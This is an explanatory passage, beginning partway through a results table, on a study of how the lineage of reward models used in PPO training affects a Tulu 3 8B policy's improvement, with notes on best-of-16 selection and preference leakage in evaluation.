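| Tulu 3 8B, trained on the Tulu preference prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
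| Tulu 3 8B, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on the Tulu prompts, with or without Skywork's data | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The table leaves out three Tulu-based reward models that performed badly on RewardBench 2. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Yet they are related to the policy too, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. The two differ in their later training, so family names are too coarse to show which models work well together.

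The Llama-based models could judge the policy's answers well. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers written by the untrained policy, the Llama-based ones gave better results than any of the Tulu-based ones. The problem arose only when the policy trained on the Llama-based models' scores. Exposure to the prompts doesn't explain the difference, because the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, which the Llama-based models had also trained on.

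This finding doesn't contradict the evidence on preference leakage, because the reward model trained the policy but did not grade it. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, so using one to evaluate a related policy could still inflate that policy's score. A developer could reasonably train with a related reward model and evaluate with an unrelated judge.

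The evidence that lineage itself causes the benefit is limited. Malik and colleagues trained only a Tulu policy, with only three Llama-based reward models. Training a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would test this, because the advantage should reverse if lineage is the cause.
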